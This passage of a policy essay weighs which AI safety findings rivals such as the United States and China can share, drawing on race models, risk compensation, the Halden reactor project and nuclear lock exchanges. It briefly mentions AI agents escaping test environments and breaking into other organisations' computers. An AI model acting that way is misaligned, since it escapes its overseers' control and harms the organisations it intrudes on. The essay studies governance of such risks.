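| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

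Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they did not advise against any of the four.

If the United States and China wrote a common standard for reporting AI accidents, they would only be recording what experts already know, so the work would not speed up AI or teach either side a new technique. Both could leave out accidents that involve military secrets. Neither would have access to the other's models, so there would be little to sabotage. The remaining danger is political, since countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. The two governments' channel for reporting serious incidents, agreed in September 2026, falls in this low-risk area.

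A joint test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks would be riskier. Developers might train their models to score well on the test, and a rival that wanted a model capable of cyberattacks could use the scores to measure its progress. The testers would also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and such techniques can improve ordinary products. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

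A realistic test would also require expert knowledge of attacks, and perhaps of a country's own weaknesses. If the partners tested models together, each might gain access to the other's models or testing computers and tamper with them. They could avoid much of this risk by writing a set of questions together and running it separately, or by choosing a less sensitive subject, such as false or biased answers. The institutes' network has concentrated on evaluations, but its members are mostly on good terms. Washington and Beijing have talked of exchanging test methods, but would find it harder to do so safely.

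Verification methods are safer to share because the partners can decide in advance what each will see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors could similarly check how much computing power an AI data centre used without seeing the model trained there. They might still learn which security systems protect the building. A partner might also plant a flaw in the checking software to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

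Infrastructure is the riskiest to share because it has so many uses. One partner can use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a dangerous system, although the others are more likely to notice this than they would be on a private cluster.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the risks with the benefits. They also did not rate methods of training models to behave well, which are among the hardest cases. If a method makes a model follow instructions more reliably, customers will want it as much as safety researchers do.

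### Separating safety methods from code

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness and thought that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. One reason is that developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because a model with a hidden fault may behave well for months, whereas an inability to write a working program is obvious at once. Outsiders can correct the developer's optimism, and they may also care more about the public than about the developer's profits.

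He worried more about openness in source code and scientific advances. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ greatly only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. A developer with a narrow lead may not have time to finish the safety work. It also can't use control systems that make its AI much slower, which a developer far ahead could accept for a while.

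Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities lets governments prepare for what is coming, but may also make developers race harder. He favoured openness about a project's goals and plans, because competitors who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to rush.

Bostrom also thought in 2017 that publishing code early does less harm than publishing it late, since early ideas will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. This argument for openness is weaker in 2026, now that companies' AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers.

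A safety method can be hard to separate from the code behind it. A deception detector designed for one company's model might reveal how that model works. An institute could instead build and publish a version for a model that anyone can download, and give the company the details it needs to adapt the detector privately. This protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a method that is itself dual-use. Each finding therefore has to be checked against Bostrom's condition about not revealing too much else.

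### How a race reduces safety

To study how competition affects safety, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

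c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. When it is small, the teams are so evenly matched that the one that takes the most risk will usually win.

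Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es, so the team gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

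s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

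s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 per cent risk.

In a third version each team knows only its own capability. The weakest teams then take the most risk, because they can win only if everyone else is weak too. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

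| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing are completely careful. Learning that they are far apart can't make them safer, but learning that they are close makes the leader drop most of its precautions, so more information raises the risk. But the last row shows that full information can be safer than knowing only one's own strength.

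*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about information. In its model, a race is less risky with full information than with private information, unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead, so it describes the kind of race in which information does the most harm.

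In both models, the information is about how capable the teams are, so the warning applies to a repository that publishes scores for each company's unreleased AI systems, but not to one that publishes a better way to detect deception. AI companies also advertise their scores, so they can no longer be completely ignorant of one another's capabilities. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in almost every version of the 2013 model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so through joint projects and shared discoveries. Pooling could make a race safer by making the competitors less hostile, even if they also learned more about one another.

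### When better safety leads to more risk

A new safety method can also change which systems developers are willing to release. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing for a strategic advantage from a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version improves a state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Each state may learn more about the technology after every round, and a state that fully understands it can deploy it without risk.

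Making the powerful version safer reduces the risk run by states that would have deployed it anyway, but it may also lead states that had held back to deploy it. This reaction, called risk compensation, can outweigh the benefit. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and both always deploy it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are using the powerful version, any further safety improvement reduces the danger.

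A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how large a safety improvement must be. A developer can release a cautious system worth $10 billion to it or a powerful one worth $16 billion. A disaster would cost it $100 billion. The cautious system has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, so after allowing for the risk it is worth 10 − 0.01 × 100, or $9 billion. The powerful system starts with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and researchers then find ways to make it safer.

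| Chance that the powerful system causes a disaster | Its value after allowing for the risk | System the developer releases | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 billion | Cautious | 1% |
| 5% | $11 billion | Powerful | 5% |
| 0.5% | $15.5 billion | Powerful | 0.5% |

Halving the powerful system's risk from 10 to 5 per cent makes a disaster five times more likely, because the developer then releases it instead of the weaker system, which has a 1 per cent risk. In this case, a finding leaves everyone safer than before only if it cuts the powerful system's risk below 1 per cent. But if competition made the powerful system worth $25 billion, the developer would release it even at a 10 per cent risk, so halving that risk would halve the chance of disaster.

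The working paper finds that sharing safety methods is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between moderate ones, because bitter rivals are already using their most dangerous technology. AI companies likewise release most of their strongest models, so many safety findings would probably reduce the danger. A finding about a model that a company has held back is more worrying, because it could persuade the company to release the model.

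Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making weaker systems safer, so that states have an attractive alternative to the powerful ones. But delay is harmful if developers are already taking the risk, and a research fund may not know whether they are.

Rules can also limit risk compensation. Suppose the law made the developer in the illustration pay for the harm to others, so that a disaster cost it $300 billion. The cautious system would then be worth $7 billion and the powerful one, at a 5 per cent risk, $1 billion, so the developer would keep the cautious system.

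A country might also share discoveries only if a rival agrees to restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses by breaking it. If the rewards for coming first are high, the deal works only when the gap between the countries falls within a certain range.

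The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* complicates Bostrom's case against sharing code. A country that is behind but still has a chance of winning may gamble on technology it doesn't understand. If hostility is high, helping it catch up can lower the risk, because it can then compete with a safer version. If hostility is moderate or the country is very far behind, it will probably wait, and helping it raises the risk. Few governments would be sure enough which case they were in to give a rival their best code.

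### Sixty years of shared reactor research

Countries have shared research on the safety of nuclear power stations since 1958, when several began using a small reactor at Halden, in Norway, for joint experiments. The Halden Reactor Project is the oldest joint project of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The Norwegian institute IFE ran the reactor, and 27 countries took part at one time or another, according to IFE's *65 years of Research on Nuclear Safety*.

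The members of the Halden Reactor Project agreed on a research programme and budget every three years. Norway paid the largest share, about 35 per cent according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project* or 30 per cent according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. At the end of the 1990s, the American nuclear regulator proposed to pay $2.85 million towards a $40 million programme (NRC 1999), which would give it access to about $14 of research for every dollar it spent.

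The Halden project's results were a club good, with technical reports going to the organisations that had signed the agreement (NRC 1996). Members also met every 18 months to discuss work done at Halden and in their own countries. Restricting the reports gave countries a reason to pay rather than free-ride, as exclusion can in other projects. Some of the data later became available on request to organisations in any NEA member country, and the project is due to complete a database of its past results at the end of 2026, according to NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*.

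Much of the research concerned nuclear fuel. Scientists measured how much gas the fuel released as it aged, how it swelled and pressed against its metal casing, and what happened when a reactor lost its cooling water. Experts elsewhere could check their computer predictions against the results, and NEA (2021) lists one such comparison for loss of cooling water. From about 1980 the project also studied people, including how control-room operators cope with stress.

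Some of these findings had commercial uses. If a power company knows exactly how much stress its fuel can bear, it can run the reactor with a wider safety margin or leave the fuel in for longer. The project studied longer fuel use as well as safety. But power companies could not use every improvement to raise performance, because national regulators limited how they ran their reactors. AI developers face fewer such limits.

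American and Chinese organisations both took part in the successor project on people and technology, which had a budget of 150 million Norwegian kroner for 2021 to 2023, according to IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*. Their participation shows that the two countries can share the cost and results of safety research while competing elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that they could share AI research, because understanding reactor fuel better gives neither country much military advantage.

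Halden was one of many such projects. By 2012 the NEA had run more than 30, with non-member countries also taking part, according to the NEA review of joint safety research. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) counted 17 in nuclear safety alone. A typical project runs a set of experiments to answer one safety question, or maintains a shared database, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*. Countries interested in the question fund the project, and others can stay out. AI safety institutes could organise work on particular tests in the same way, without agreeing on everything else.

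The reactor's closure showed a weakness in the arrangement, which shared the cost of the research programme among members but left much of the financial risk with the host, IFE. IFE closed the reactor in June 2018 after losing more than €18 million on its nuclear operations over seven years. The institute said the reactor involved business risks greater than it could handle alone, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NEA then had to set up a new framework to continue such experiments at other reactors.

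### Locks for a rival's bombs

Nuclear weapons are a harder test than power stations because a safer weapon may also be more useful to its owner. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when nuclear powers have nevertheless helped rivals with safety and security. One of his cases is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding's study, say this happened because both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

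More complex techniques are harder to share. Ding attributes this to their dependence on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Engineers usually pass it on by working side by side. For locks built deep into a warhead, this would have required foreign engineers to discuss details of the warhead itself, which secrecy ruled out. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared giving away weapon designs.

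Methods of guarding nuclear material were easier to discuss because they reveal less about the bomb itself. American specialists exchanged them with Russia from 1994 to 2005 and with China from 1994 to 1999. The exchange with China ended amid American accusations of espionage. Regular contact had made cooperation possible, but cooperation also depended on political trust, which could disappear quickly.

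AI safety findings probably differ in the same way. A company can understand a standard for reporting accidents by reading it. But it may need weeks of help from a deception detector's builders to adapt the detector to a new frontier model, and they may need to see the model's internal workings. The most useful help could therefore require the contact that governments and companies are least willing to allow. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can share working software, which conveys more of their know-how than a drawing of a lock. But the software may need extensive changes before it works on a different model.

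### What to publish and what to restrict

Taken together, these arguments support publishing most safety findings, with a closed group for those that would mainly help attackers or competitors. One way to divide them is:

| Finding | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and reporting accidents | Everyone | They mostly record existing knowledge |
| Evidence that a common test is unreliable | Everyone | Other testers can avoid relying on it |
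| Methods of checking how much computing power a developer used | Everyone, but without details of particular sites | Outsiders can look for ways to cheat |
| Safety methods that hardly improve performance | Everyone | Every developer needs them |
| Detailed tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Trusted evaluators | The questions and techniques could guide an attacker |
| An unrepaired flaw in a model | Its developer and affected institutes, then everyone | Early publication would help attackers |
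| A training method that improves both safety and performance | A closed group until someone measures both effects | The balance could go either way |

A closed group that contains only allies may leave out the developers who most need a finding. If American and European institutes discover how to stop agents escaping from test environments but don't tell Chinese companies, those companies' agents could still escape. The group could share the method with them while withholding the techniques it used to provoke the escapes. It could also describe the problem publicly, so others know to look for it.

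Secrecy also needs limits, because a laboratory could abuse any exception to a quick-publication rule like the Bermuda Principles. Outside reviewers could decide each case and set a publication date. If they still thought a finding was dangerous on that date, they would have to vote again and give a reason. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have not yet agreed on a rule like this for their own sensitive findings.

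### How to find out what developers do with safety findings

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on judgement, and the race models depend on assumptions. Neither is based on records of what AI companies did after receiving a safety method. Such records could show how much a method helps a rival and whether developers use it to develop AI faster.

A research fund could measure a method's effect on capability before publishing it. It would give the method and equal budgets to two teams working on the same model, one trying to make it safer and the other trying to make it more capable. If the first team greatly reduced dangerous behaviour and the second gained almost nothing, publication would be safe in this respect. If the second team made as much progress as developers normally make in six months, the fund should consider sharing the method only within a closed group. The teams would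 need to work on a strong model, because a method may affect weak ones differently.

The fund could test whether developers respond to safety gains by moving faster. It would offer a method to a randomly chosen half of interested companies, and to the other half six months later. It would record how long each company tested its systems before release, how powerful the systems were, what they were allowed to do without human approval, and how many accidents followed. There are too few frontier developers for a reliable trial, but many more companies build agents on top of frontier models and could take part. The first group would have to keep the method to itself for those six months, so the trial should not include urgent repairs.

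The fund should count total accidents as well as accidents per hour of use. If a method halves accidents per hour, but companies trust their agents more and run them for three times as many hours, total accidents would rise by 50 per cent. The fund needs the group that waits to help it judge whether the companies would have expanded anyway.

Rare catastrophes would not show up in such a trial, so researchers would have to rely on warning signs such as shorter testing and looser controls. If companies that received safety methods kept their precautions and had fewer serious accidents, the case for wide publication would be much stronger. If they regularly cut testing or released models they had held back, governments would have reason to share some methods only with developers that accept limits on how they use them.
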